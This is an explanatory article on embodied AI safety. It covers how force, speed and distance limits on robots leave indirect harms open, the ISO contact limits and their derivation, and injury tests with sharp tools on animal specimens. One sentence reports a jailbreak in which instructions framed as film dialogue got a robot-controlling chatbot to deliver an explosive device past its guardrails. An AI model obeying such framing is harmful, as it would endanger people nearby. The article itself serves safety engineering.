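# Action-level constraints and indirect harm in embodied AI

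## Limits on a robot's actions and the harms they leave open

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a car. Engineers commonly make these machines safe by limiting what they do at each moment: how hard they press, how fast they move, how close they come and what they touch. These limits prevent some harms very well but leave others open. A robot arm that keeps to its limits and bumps a factory worker slowly and lightly does not injure the worker. Within the same limits, the arm can hand a toddler a mug of hot coffee just as slowly and lightly, and the coffee can scald the child.

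An action-level constraint is a limit on what a machine does at a given moment (its force, speed, distance or contact) that a controller can check without predicting later consequences. Consequence-level harm is the injury or loss that people suffer as a direct or indirect result of the machine's action or inaction. Engineers measure the constraint at the machine rather than at the person who may be harmed. When the robot's own body causes the injury, limiting its force comes close to limiting the injury, but the link is weaker when the harm comes through something else, such as hot coffee.

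Researchers use similar examples. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, ask whether AI models know that nobody should hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, argue that robots need safeguards that take account of context. Their senior author, George Pappas, explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The robot's arm may tilt the kettle in exactly the same way in both cases.

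### Why engineers limit actions

For a long time, the harms that action limits leave open mattered little. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) write in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that until recently, robot safety research was mostly about avoiding collisions and reducing hazards close to the robot. Those hazards are most of the danger from a welding arm that repeats one motion all day. Alexander Robey told Penn Engineering that shutting robots down at preset limits was often enough, because people could anticipate most of the risks.

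Limiting a robot's speed and force also makes engineering sense. Sensors in the joints measure both more or less directly, without any information about what else is in the room. A safety controller, separate from the computer that runs the AI model, can check each reading every few milliseconds and cut power to the motors if a reading exceeds its limit. The arm takes somewhat longer to stop, but the model cannot override the cutoff.

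A force limit built into separate hardware is useful because it still works when the model controlling the robot makes a mistake or is tricked. Penn Engineering describes a case in which instructions written as film dialogue got a chatbot in control of a robot to deliver an explosive device, despite the manufacturer's guardrails. A separate force limit would have stayed in effect, but the robot could have delivered the device without exceeding it.

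Robot makers also build protective behaviour into the models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes models that stop work when they detect a person entering their area, but adds that the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer planning model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes only once the area is clear. The same model can identify when important events happen in a video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at a quarter of a metre per second covers about 24 centimetres in that time. The comparison is rough because the score measures accuracy on video, not reaction time, but it suggests why engineers would not want to rely on the model alone to protect people from the arm.

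Limits on a robot's actions are also easier to test. Before a robot goes on sale, an engineer can drive its arm into a force gauge and read the peak force. No comparable test exists for a requirement that the robot never do anything that leads to a burn, because there are endless possible combinations of kitchens, mugs and children.

Predicting the consequences of an action is also difficult. Jindal and colleagues built a test from injury reports collected at about 100 American hospitals. Given a written scene, the three leading models of September 2025 picked the most likely injury from four choices 92.3% of the time on average. When models had to judge whether a proposed action would remove, reduce, raise or not affect the risk, the top score was about 74%. Those models are now more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do. The drop between the two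 tasks is more interesting, because a robot has to do the harder one whenever it chooses an action by its consequences. Smaller models, which can run quickly on board a robot, generally did worse.

### Action safety and decision safety

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on robots that use large, broadly trained AI models for much of their seeing and planning, distinguishes action safety from decision safety. Action safety means keeping the robot's physical execution within well-defined constraints, such as avoiding collisions and using safe force. Decision safety means that the robot's behaviour is appropriate given the objects involved and what is going on around them. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must not put a soft toy on a hot stove, even though it could do so without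 exceeding any force limit. A third category, human-centred safety, covers whether people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time.

Kim and colleagues state that action-level mechanisms cannot reason about harmful intent, mistakes in the task, or hazards that depend on meaning, and that checks on decisions cannot guarantee physical safety while the robot moves. They therefore propose using both. A "decision gate" screens each plan before the robot starts on it and can send the plan back or ask the user what they meant. An "action gate" checks motor commands just before they reach the motors. The robot's AI model should not be able to bypass either gate, and the gates should share neither parameters nor training objectives with it.

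The paper makes a design argument using worked examples, without experiments, and acknowledges a weakness. A decision gate that has to understand hot stoves will probably rely on a foundation model too. The two models may share training data and therefore make the same mistake about a stove. The action gate avoids this problem if its limits are simple physical ones, but such limits also prevent it from recognizing the danger of a hot stove.

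*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, similarly separates high-level reasoning about "semantic" safety from low-level physical systems for functions such as collision avoidance. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes the same combination for the next generation. Parada also describes a new test of whether the planning model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure.

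The 2014 international standard for personal care robots covers a robot's decisions as well as its movements. BSI's consumer guide to the standard, *Robots at your service*, lists speed limits and safe stops, but also requirements to make wrong decisions less likely and to reduce the harm when a robot makes one. For instance, a robot that carries people should make sure that its passenger is properly seated before it sets off. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a research lab for robot safety, write about harms "downstream of immediate action", such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler. Their claim that existing safety standards cover only immediate harm on impact goes too far. The guide does, however, describe a manufacturer working through foreseeable hazards for a particular model of robot. That process suits a machine with one job, but it is much less clear how it would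 suit a humanoid that takes any instruction its owner can think of. A replacement for the 2014 standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by mid-2026.

The two kinds of safety can overlap. Kim and colleagues imagine a household robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring software recognises that the pan is hot and widens the keep-out zone around the child to 1.0 metre, compared with 0.3 metres for collision risk alone. The action gate then enforces that distance, slows the robot and steers it to a placement spot farther away. The distances are illustrative.

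Still, the example shows that a simple limit can account for consequences if another part of the system supplies the necessary information. If the software misclassifies the hot pan as cold, the gate will enforce a clearance of 0.3 metres and detect no error. Clearance rules also work less well for coffee than for pans, because handing someone a mug means reducing the distance to almost nothing. The rule must either forbid every handover or rely on information about who is reaching for the mug.

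### Three indirect routes to harm

A robot can cause harm through objects and tools even when its own body stays within a set limit. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give the example of a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Even if the hand sets the glass down gently, the glass slides off and breaks after the hand lets go. Gravity supplies the energy, and the robot may be in another room by the time someone steps on the pieces.

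An omission is a failure to do something that would have prevented a harm. In one scene from the test by Jindal and colleagues, based on a real hospital report, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The proposed action is to tell the grandmother at once. A robot that saw the child and went on folding laundry would not break any limit on force, speed or distance. Even a robot that stands still satisfies every upper limit on its movement, so tightening those limits can never require it to help.

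Harm can also result from other people's actions. Suppose a delivery robot stops on a narrow pavement for a woman coming the other way with a pushchair. She steps into the road to get round it and a car hits her. The robot obeyed its distance limit, and the woman and the driver each made their own choice. How much of such a harm should count against the robot's maker is partly a legal question, which courts approach through the doctrine of proximate cause.

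Real cases mix these routes. The coffee reaches the toddler in an object, and then the toddler tips it.

### When a limit rules out a harm

A limit rules out a harm only if every causal route to that harm depends on the limited quantity and the limit is tight enough to block each route.

A robot arm can bruise a worker only by pressing on them hard enough to damage tissue, so a cap on contact pressure covers every way the arm itself can cause this harm. If the cap is below the pressure at which this particular worker bruises, the arm cannot bruise them while the cap holds. Safety documents for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people, set numerical limits on this basis.

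The coffee causes harm through a different chain of events. Someone brews it, the arm lifts the mug, the child takes it, the mug tips, and hot liquid runs over the child's skin. The burn does not depend on the force between arm and child, so cutting the force limit to a tenth of its value would not make it less severe. It does depend on the coffee's temperature. A cap on the temperature of any drink the robot carries would address every way such a drink could scald someone, provided the cap was low enough. A cap of 70 °C would be too high, because coffee at that temperature still scalds.

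Whether a limit on a robot's actions can prevent a harm depends on how the harm is described. One limit can cover the few ways that "a scald from a drink the robot carried" could happen. "A scald to the child" could happen in many more ways, including from a kettle the robot never touched, and no limit on what the robot carries can prevent those. Someone who says that a robot's limits make it safe may mean safe from the first kind of harm, while the listener is thinking of the second.

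The condition tests whether a limit guarantees that a harm won't happen, and most of what protects people in ordinary life would fail it. A limit that fails can still be useful. A slow robot arm spills less coffee than a fast one, so a speed limit makes scalds rarer without ruling them out.

Some manufacturers limit which objects a robot can handle as well as how it moves. Before the robotics company 1X shipped NEO, its humanoid for the home, its chief executive said the robot cannot pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. Such a rule would stop a robot from bringing a grandfather hot coffee that could burn his toddler grandchild, at least when the robot can tell that the mug is hot. The rule protects the toddler, but the grandfather has to fetch his own coffee.

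An investigator applying the condition to an accident first asks what the designers limited and whether the robot stayed within the limit. If it did not, the accident is evidence of poor enforcement, but only weak evidence about what limits can prevent. The investigator then asks where the harmful energy or act came from, such as the robot's motors, a hot liquid, a falling load, a passing car or a person's decision. The answer usually shows whether the harm came about through the quantity that was limited.

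The remaining question is which rule would have prevented the harm. It might be a stricter limit on the same quantity, a limit on a different quantity, or a requirement that the robot predict what people will do next. In hindsight, some rule would have prevented almost any accident. A ban on handing anything to anyone, for example, would have prevented the harm to the toddler. A candidate rule must therefore be one that the robot could have checked at the time with the sensors it had, and it must still let the robot do its job.

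## The contact limits for collaborative robots

Factory robots traditionally worked behind fences. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold lighter collaborative robots, or cobots, that can work without fences. Engineers set a separate numerical limit on a cobot's contact with each region of the human body. Few action-level constraints in robotics are as detailed or as directly linked to injury.

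The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016) published the contact limits in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with a note that the values for power and force limiting "are expected to evolve in future editions". In February 2025, ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot installations. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a critical review of the limits, reports that Annex M of the new standard repeats them unchanged. Annex M is "informative", which means it offers guidance. Anyone who claims to meet the standard does have to follow the annex on safe distances, which is "normative".

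The 2025 edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and an application includes the robot, its gripper, the workpieces, the program and the machinery around it. The payload matters because, as ISO notes, a hot metal bolt can do harm that a much larger box of tissues cannot. Zanella and colleagues consider it dangerous to believe that a cobot's design makes it safe whatever it does.

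The standard therefore does account for what the robot holds, mainly at the planning stage, through the judgement of the engineer who sets up the installation.

### Keeping a safe distance

ISO/TS 15066 describes four ways for a robot to share a space with people:

- **Safety-rated monitored stop:** the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding:** a person leads the arm by hand.
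- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the robot may move near people as long as it stays far enough away to stop before it reaches them.
- **Power and force limiting:** the robot may touch people, but the force and pressure must stay under set values.

Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) point out in *New standards for industrial robots* that the 2025 edition no longer counts the monitored stop as a collaborative capability. That edition keeps the other three.

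For speed and separation monitoring, the engineer adds up everything that could close the gap before the robot comes to rest:

S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z

S is the smallest distance allowed between the person and the robot's moving parts. Sₕ is how far the person can walk while the system reacts and the robot brakes. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and Sₛ is its braking distance. C allows for an arm or hand that reaches into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. Z combines the standard's two separate terms for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system does not measure how fast the person is moving, the usual assumption is a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second.

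Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes evenly over another 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the person can cover 0.64 metres, while the robot covers 0.10 metres before braking and 0.15 metres while braking. Adding 0.20 metres for C and Z together brings the required distance to 1.09 metres. If the robot slows to a quarter of that speed and its braking time shrinks in proportion, the required distance falls to about half a metre. A robot can therefore let people come closer by slowing down as they approach.

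The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, so the controller does not have to predict where they are going. This makes the rule easy to check, but it also means that the guarantee fails for someone who runs. At 3 metres per second, the person in the example would cover 1.2 metres before the robot stopped, which is more than the safe distance.

The formula also applies only to the robot's moving parts. If a workpiece slips out of the gripper mid-swing, it can cross the gap after the robot has stopped. Grippers and power loss are covered in separate clauses of the standard, so the installer has to prevent that accident by other means.

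### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

Power and force limiting assumes that the robot will sometimes touch someone. ISO/TS 15066 distinguishes quasi-static contact, which traps a body part, from transient contact, a brief impact after which the body part can recoil. People tolerate more force in a brief impact, so the transient limits are at least twice the quasi-static ones. For the hand, the limits are 140 newtons when trapped and 280 newtons, about the weight of a 28-kilogram object, in a brief impact.

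A sensor can measure the force of an impact only after the impact has begun, so engineers convert the force limit into a limit on the robot's speed before contact. Zanella and colleagues set out the derivation, which treats the collision as two blocks with a spring between them.

In this model, the robot is a block of mass M moving at speed v, the hand is a block of mass m at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness k. M is the robot's effective mass at the point and in the direction of contact, which differs from the mass of the whole arm.

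As the robot presses into the hand, the robot slows down and the hand speeds up. The spring is shortest, and the force highest, at the moment when both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is Mv/(M + m). The two blocks then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and the difference is

½μv², where μ = Mm/(M + m).

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. The missing energy is now in the compressed spring. A spring that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/2k, so

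½μv² = F²/2k, which gives v = F/√(μk).

If F is the highest force allowed, v is the highest speed allowed.

In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) list the specification's values for a hand as a mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre (75,000 newtons per metre). If a robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms and the hand is free to move, the reduced mass is 0.57 kilograms and the speed limit is 1.36 metres per second.

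If the hand is resting against a table and cannot recoil, it behaves as though it were infinitely heavy. The reduced mass then rises to the robot's full 10 kilograms, and the speed limit drops to 0.32 metres per second.

| | Hand free to recoil | Hand backed by a table |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced mass | 0.57 kg | 10 kg |
| Speed at which the force peaks at 280 N | 1.36 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Robot's kinetic energy at that speed | 9.2 J | 0.52 J |
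| Energy stored in the flesh at the peak | 0.52 J | 0.52 J |

The robot and the permitted force are the same in both columns, but with a table behind the hand, the safe speed is less than a quarter of what it is for a free hand. A robot's force sensors cannot detect the table before the impact. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification's speed calculation does not explicitly cover trapped body parts. They recommend using the infinite-mass version of the calculation wherever a body part cannot recoil. Even at the lower speed, the robot has to back off quickly, because the 140-newton limit applies if it keeps pressing.

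A heavier load also lowers the speed limit much more when the hand is trapped. If a workpiece raises the robot's effective mass from 10 to 20 kilograms, the limit falls from 0.32 to 0.23 metres per second for a trapped hand, but only from 1.36 to 1.34 for a free one.

The speed in the formula is the relative speed of the robot and the hand. A worker who reaches towards the arm at 1 metre per second uses up most of the speed allowed for a free hand, leaving the robot only 0.36 metres per second. If the worker swings a hand into the arm fast enough, the force can exceed the limit even if the robot is standing still.

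The calculation also ends at the moment of greatest force. In the free-hand example, the flesh absorbs only about an eighteenth of the robot's energy, and the hand moves away at 1.3 metres per second or more. If a hot surface or sharp edge is behind the hand, the hand hits it next. Zanella and colleagues mention that designers should consider such secondary motion, but the speed limit does not account for it.

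### Where the numbers come from

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz, which Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014) reported in *Kollaborierende Roboter*. The researchers tested 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. They slowly pressed a small metal plunger with rounded edges against each point until the volunteer felt the pressure turn into pain. *Pain threshold map*, published by the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes this threshold as a sign that mechanical overload is beginning. The threshold varies from person to person, and in the same person from one occasion to another.

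Pain is a useful basis for a limit because it usually begins well before injury, and researchers can measure it without harming volunteers. The limits are set at the 75th percentile of the measured pain thresholds. Three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain at or below that pressure, so a contact right at the limit would hurt most people slightly.

Many of the force limits have a weaker basis. *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* (Behrens and Zimmermann, 2021) calls the existing limits preliminary because they came from a literature survey and nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The same is true of the stiffness values. The hand calculation above therefore uses two unverified numbers, a force of 280 newtons and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. An error in the force matters more, because the speed limit is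 proportional to the force but varies inversely with the square root of the stiffness.

To replace the preliminary values, the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg tested 112 people between 2015 and 2019. For pinching, the researchers used a device much like the one in Mainz. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum at the volunteer, usually raising its speed by 0.05 metres per second each time, until the volunteer said it hurt. They used a metal block and a softer, foam-covered disc. Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because of the nerves close to it. None of the volunteers was injured, even slightly. At many points on the body, women felt pain at lower forces than men did.

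The results suggest that the existing limits are about right for some parts of the body and too high for others. The researchers proposed a limit of 250 newtons for a blunt impact on the back of the hand, close to the current 280. For the shoulder joint, they proposed 100 newtons, well below the current limit of 420 for the back and shoulders.

Exceeding a pain threshold does not necessarily cause an injury. Early studies put the force that causes bruising or swelling at roughly three times the force that first causes pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* tested 40 men and found that the most force they could bear was about four times the force at which pain began. These margins are reassuring for the hand but less so for the shoulder, where the current limit is more than four times the proposed one. If the factor of three holds there, a robot could bruise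 someone's shoulder while staying within the current limit.

Measured thresholds also depend heavily on the method. The Fraunhofer researchers retested pinching on a control group of 11 people with the same kind of metal block as in Mainz. The Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as theirs. The gap was largest at the abdomen, with 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz and 49 at Fraunhofer. The control group was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) tested 90 Korean men in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, and their values were much closer to Fraunhofer's. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, an impact study with 37 people, also found considerable differences between studies and attributed them to different contact conditions.

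The new data did not change the limits in the 2025 standard. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the researchers have submitted their results to the standards committees, which will take them into account in the next revision. According to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, work on a successor document about biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025. The committees cannot change only the force limits. Behrens and Zimmermann warn that test devices built with the old stiffness values would give wrong results against the new limits, which could put workers at serious risk. Researchers are also still refining the measurements. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, studied how the size of the contact surface affects pain, in order to build a pain-sensitive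 dummy for robot tests.

### What happens in real collisions

Kirschner and colleagues checked the speed formula against four commercial robot arms. They set each arm to a speed at which the formula predicted a peak force of no more than 280 newtons on a trapped hand, then drove it into a force-measuring device with the stiffness of a hand. They tested each arm at two positions. The eight measured peaks ranged from 228 to 427 newtons, and five were over the limit.

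A better estimate of the robot's mass did not solve the problem. The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load, but the true value changes with the arm's pose. For one robot, the researchers used a full dynamic model to calculate the effective mass at the point of impact. The result was lower than the specification's estimate and therefore allowed a higher speed, and the forces were 347 and 413 newtons.

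For the back, however, the formula overestimated the force. At the speeds calculated for a trapped body part, the arms produced between 147 and 311 newtons, below the limit of 420. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that engineers should not rely on the formula for brief impacts on a trapped body part. A reliable model would also need to include how quickly the robot detects a collision and how far it travels while braking.

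Their paper also identifies a problem with how ISO/TS 15066 defines transient contact. One passage defines it by whether the person can recoil, while another also mentions how long the contact lasts. Many cobots back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a robot might trap a hand against a table for only a fraction of a second. Some engineers would call that transient because it is brief, and others quasi-static because the hand cannot move. An engineer who treats it as an ordinary transient impact might allow around 1.25 metres per second. Kirschner and colleagues did not run the test at that speed because they expected forces above 500 newtons, more than their measuring device could take.

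These results show a problem with how the force limit is applied, and they are little evidence against limiting force itself. If the robot had kept to the limit of 280 newtons, the force on the hand would not have exceeded 280 newtons. But engineers enforce the force limit partly through a speed limit, and they use a simplified model to relate speed to force.

The usual remedy is to measure the force and pressure of contact. DGUV's guide *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) tells manufacturers and installers to test the likely contacts with a device that records both. The application fails if either value is too high. Padding lowers the pressure by spreading the force over a larger area, but a padded arm can still injure deeper tissue or knock someone over. A pointed tool can produce high pressure even with a small force. The guide also tells designers to lay out the workspace so that the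 robot does not touch anyone's head, and it rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx.

Measuring contact forces takes too long to repeat for every new motion of a general-purpose humanoid. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 52 minutes to find a safe speed for one contact point and one body part, and they estimate a little over five hours for three contact points and two body parts. DGUV lists a change of program or parts among the reasons the forces may change and need inspecting again.

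An alternative is to build a robot too weak to exceed the limits. The 2025 standards call such machines Class I. According to Ferraro and colleagues, a Class I arm has moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kilograms, a top speed of 250 millimetres per second and a maximum force of 50 newtons. The arm's construction has to keep it within these values without relying on software or safety functions.

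Ferraro and colleagues write that 50 newtons is below the pain threshold for every part of the body in the Mainz study, but in the study of 40 men, the average threshold at the most sensitive point was about 24 newtons. Even so, a Class I arm is unlikely to injure an adult by pressing on them with a blunt surface, but it is strong enough to lift a full mug of coffee.

### What designers have to foresee

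The contact limits are only one part of making an installation safe. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, sets out how designers should identify and reduce all of a machine's risks. They first define the machine's limits, such as its intended use, the space it needs and how long it will last. They then list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, they change the design, add protective equipment or warn users about the remaining risk, in that order of preference.

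Designers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, which means using a machine in a way its designer did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. In the draft of its revised edition, ISO lists such misuse together with unintended behaviour by the operator. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, argues in its note *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* that standards should cover this misuse as well as the intended use.

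According to DGUV's guide, people can be expected, for example, to reach into a robot's work area by reflex, lean over to see what the robot is doing, step in when something goes wrong, and try to catch or pick up falling parts. If a worker is likely to grab for a falling part, the designer cannot dismiss the resulting injury as the worker's fault. The designer might add a tray to catch the part, or make sure the arm will not trap a hand that reaches for it.

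Risk assessment can therefore address some of the harms that force and speed limits do not prevent. A designer who knows that a robot will carry hot bolts can cover them, choose a gripper that will not drop them, or put up a guard. A person predicts the harm by studying the task in advance, and the robot only has to follow the resulting rules.

### What the standard leaves out

ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited and the people near the robot are working adults. It does not apply to several other uses, including medical robots, service robots that the public can access, and consumer products for the home (ISO, 2025).

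The standard separately lists hazards that it does not cover. These include "handling loads the nature of which could lead to dangerous situations", with molten metals, acids, bases and radiating materials as examples, and hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access". The standard also excludes hazards from processing materials such as food, and from the movement of robots mounted on mobile platforms.

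Companies must still address these excluded hazards. Other standards may apply, and according to DGUV's guide, legal requirements remain in force. A factory that pours molten metal needs rules for handling it, whether a robot or a person does the pouring. But an installer cannot cite ISO 10218-2 as evidence that a robot carries acid safely.

ISO 12100 does not deal with damage to property, domestic animals or the environment, according to ISO. If a robot ruined a customer's carpet, neither standard's safety assessment would cover the loss.

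The robot that hands hot coffee to a toddler falls outside ISO 10218-2 because it is a consumer product and the person at risk is a child in a home. ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to non-industrial robots either, although it states that its safety principles can be useful in other areas of robotics. A manufacturer could reasonably use the same method to set limits on how hard a home robot presses, but would need new measurements because the Mainz volunteers were all healthy adults.

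## A screwdriver in the robot's gripper

Suppose a robot arm presses on a worker's trapped hand with 140 newtons, the highest force the contact limits allow. If the arm touches the hand with a flat surface of 1 square centimetre, the pressure is 140 newtons per square centimetre. If it presses with a screwdriver tip that touches only 1 square millimetre, the pressure is 100 times higher, or 14,000 newtons per square centimetre. Even a Class I arm, which cannot push harder than 50 newtons, could reach 5,000 newtons per square centimetre with the same screwdriver.

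The industrial standard limits pressure as well as force, so the screwdriver would exceed the pressure limit even while the arm stayed within the force limit. The robot cannot easily detect this because its joint sensors measure force, and they give the same reading whether the arm is pushing with a foam ball or a screwdriver. The pressure limits also come from tests with blunt plungers, and the standards advise designers to keep edges and corners out of any contact, which is not completely possible for a robot that drives screws.

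An engineer could try to correct for the tip by slowing the arm. According to Zanella and colleagues, the standard's model allows a speed proportional to the contact area. In the earlier example, an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms could approach a trapped hand at 0.32 metres per second. With a hundredth of the contact area and the same permitted pressure, the limit drops to 3.2 millimetres per second, and the arm would need about a minute and a half to travel 30 centimetres. This calculation is crude because it assumes that flesh is as stiff under a point as under a flat plate. It also bases the limit on the onset of pain, although the worse danger from a screwdriver is a wound.

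### Drop tests on pig claws and chicken legs

In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped weights onto animal parts that stood in for human fingers, to measure when sharp objects break the skin. They struck 117 pig dew claws (the small toes at the back of the foot) and 39 chicken drumsticks in three places each, for 351 impacts on pig and 117 on chicken.

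The falling weight carried one of three aluminium shapes, none with rounded edges:

- **Wedge:** a straight edge where two faces meet at 90 degrees.
- **Pointed corner:** the tip of a tetrahedron, which the paper calls an "edge".
- **Sheet:** a plate 1.5 millimetres thick, like the side of a circuit board.

The masses ranged from 0.5 to 8 kilograms and the speeds from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. A falling object reaches the lowest of those speeds after about 2 millimetres and the highest after about 20 centimetres. The specimen lay on a support and could not recoil, as if the robot had caught a finger against a table. After each impact, the researchers looked for marks on the skin, then cut the specimen open to check the muscle and bone.

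All three shapes mostly left imprints on the pig claws or cut their skin. The sheet also damaged bone at speeds above 1 metre per second when the mass was 2.6 kilograms. Above the same speed, the pointed corner injured tissue under the skin with masses as low as 0.6 kilograms. The paper lists these deeper injuries as muscle damage in one passage and bone damage in another. The impacts on the drumsticks mostly damaged muscle and broke bones.

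The average peak forces, in newtons, varied widely with the shape and the animal:

| | Wedge | Pointed corner | Sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig, imprint only | 498 | 197 | 350 |
| Pig, skin cut | 1,279 | 496 | 860 |
| Pig, bone injury | none | 796 | 1,469 |
| Chicken, skin cut | 93 | 78 | 94 |
| Chicken, bone injury | 137 | 95 | 168 |

The existing limit of 280 newtons for a brief impact on the hand would not have protected the drumsticks, whose bones broke at much lower forces on average. For the pig claws, the average cutting force was above the limit, even with the pointed corner. But the forces in that group had a standard deviation of 391 newtons, which suggests that some cuts happened below 280 newtons. A force limit would probably have prevented many of the cuts to pig skin, but not all.

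Human finger bones may be more like those in the pig claws than those in the drumsticks, since chicken bones are hollow. The sheet injured pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons. In an earlier study that clamped fingers from human cadavers in car windows, most fractures began between 1,011 and 2,129 newtons, with outliers as low as 291.

Injury to human skin is harder to judge from these tests. Pig skin is 1 to 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 on the back of a human hand, and slaughterhouses heat-treat pigs, which toughens the skin. Chicken skin is thinner than human skin, at 0.6 to 1.5 millimetres. Cutting the pig skin took six to fourteen times as much force as cutting the chicken skin, depending on the shape, and the tests cannot show where human skin falls between the two. Dead tissue also does not reliably show bruises. The researchers had only three specimens for each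 combination of mass and speed, so they did not attempt a statistical analysis.

The tests also provide little evidence about steady pressing. After the impact, the weight rested on the specimen with a force of only about 6 to 36 newtons, so nobody measured what a screwdriver does to a finger under a sustained force of 140 newtons.

### Trying the limits on a real robot

The researchers then used their results to choose speeds for a robot holding a real tool. They treated a Phillips screwdriver as the pointed corner, a cautious choice because its edges are bevelled. They treated a breadboard, a flat board for building electronic circuits, as the sheet. For each task they put the arm in a pose that gave it a low effective mass, 1.50 kilograms with the screwdriver and 1.92 with the breadboard. The arm then drove the object into a pig claw tied against a wooden wall.

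At 0.1 metres per second, the screwdriver hit the bone as intended in 16 of 19 attempts. It left eight imprints and no cuts or deeper injuries. At 0.2 metres per second, the breadboard hit in all 13 attempts and left 13 imprints and nothing worse.

These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even if the hits were independent, 16 without a cut would be compatible with a true rate of about one cut in six. The speeds are also far below the 2 metres per second a light arm can reach. The screwdriver still moved about 30 times as fast as the 3.2 millimetres per second in the rough calculation above. Part of that difference comes from the lighter arm and part from accepting contact that may hurt but does not break the skin.

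A limit of 0.5 metres per second is too generous as a general rule for avoiding open injuries. Kirschner and colleagues concluded that impacts below that speed seem feasible without such injuries, depending on the mass, but in a follow-up paper they reported that speeds of 0.25 metres per second or more "easily caused skin cuts" in the same drop tests.

### When the hand can move away

A hand in open space recoils when the robot hits it. Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets* with two pendulums, one carrying a pig's foot or dew claw and the other the sharp shape. The first pendulum weighed about as much as a person's forearm or whole arm, and the second simulated a robot with an effective mass of 3 to 9 kilograms.

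Across 720 impacts at up to 2 metres per second, the pointed corner cut the skin 54% of the time with the lighter arm and 63% with the heavier one. At up to 0.5 metres per second, these rates fell to 0% and 17%, and the wedge and sheet caused no cuts. No impact at up to 1 metre per second damaged tendon or bone. The back of the foot withstood faster impacts than the claws, so a limit that protects fingers should be stricter than the back of the hand needs.

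A robot can safely move faster when the hand it might hit is free rather than trapped, but estimates of how much faster differ. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer et al., 2024) summarises the pendulum study as showing that critical skin injuries to a free hand occur at 5 to 20 times the impact speed needed for a trapped one. The pendulum study itself reports only that the masses and speeds were "more than double". The energy limits that Thumm and colleagues derive from the two experiments imply about three to six times the speed for a hand at equal mass. An engineer should therefore not multiply a trapped-hand speed limit by 20 to get the limit for a free hand.

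Most accidental contacts are also glancing, since people rarely move exactly in line with the robot. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) ran 1,080 more pendulum tests with the shapes striking at an angle. Skin injuries were more common at 70 degrees than at 45, and head-on impacts from the earlier study looked worse than either. If that holds, a limit set for head-on impacts also covers glancing ones, so a robot does not have to predict the angle of a collision.

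The evidence is weakest for the most dangerous shape, the pointed corner. The paper puts its threshold in glancing contact at 0.78 joules. The gentlest impact in the study carried about 0.7 joules, so the true threshold could be lower, and the researchers call for tests with less energy.

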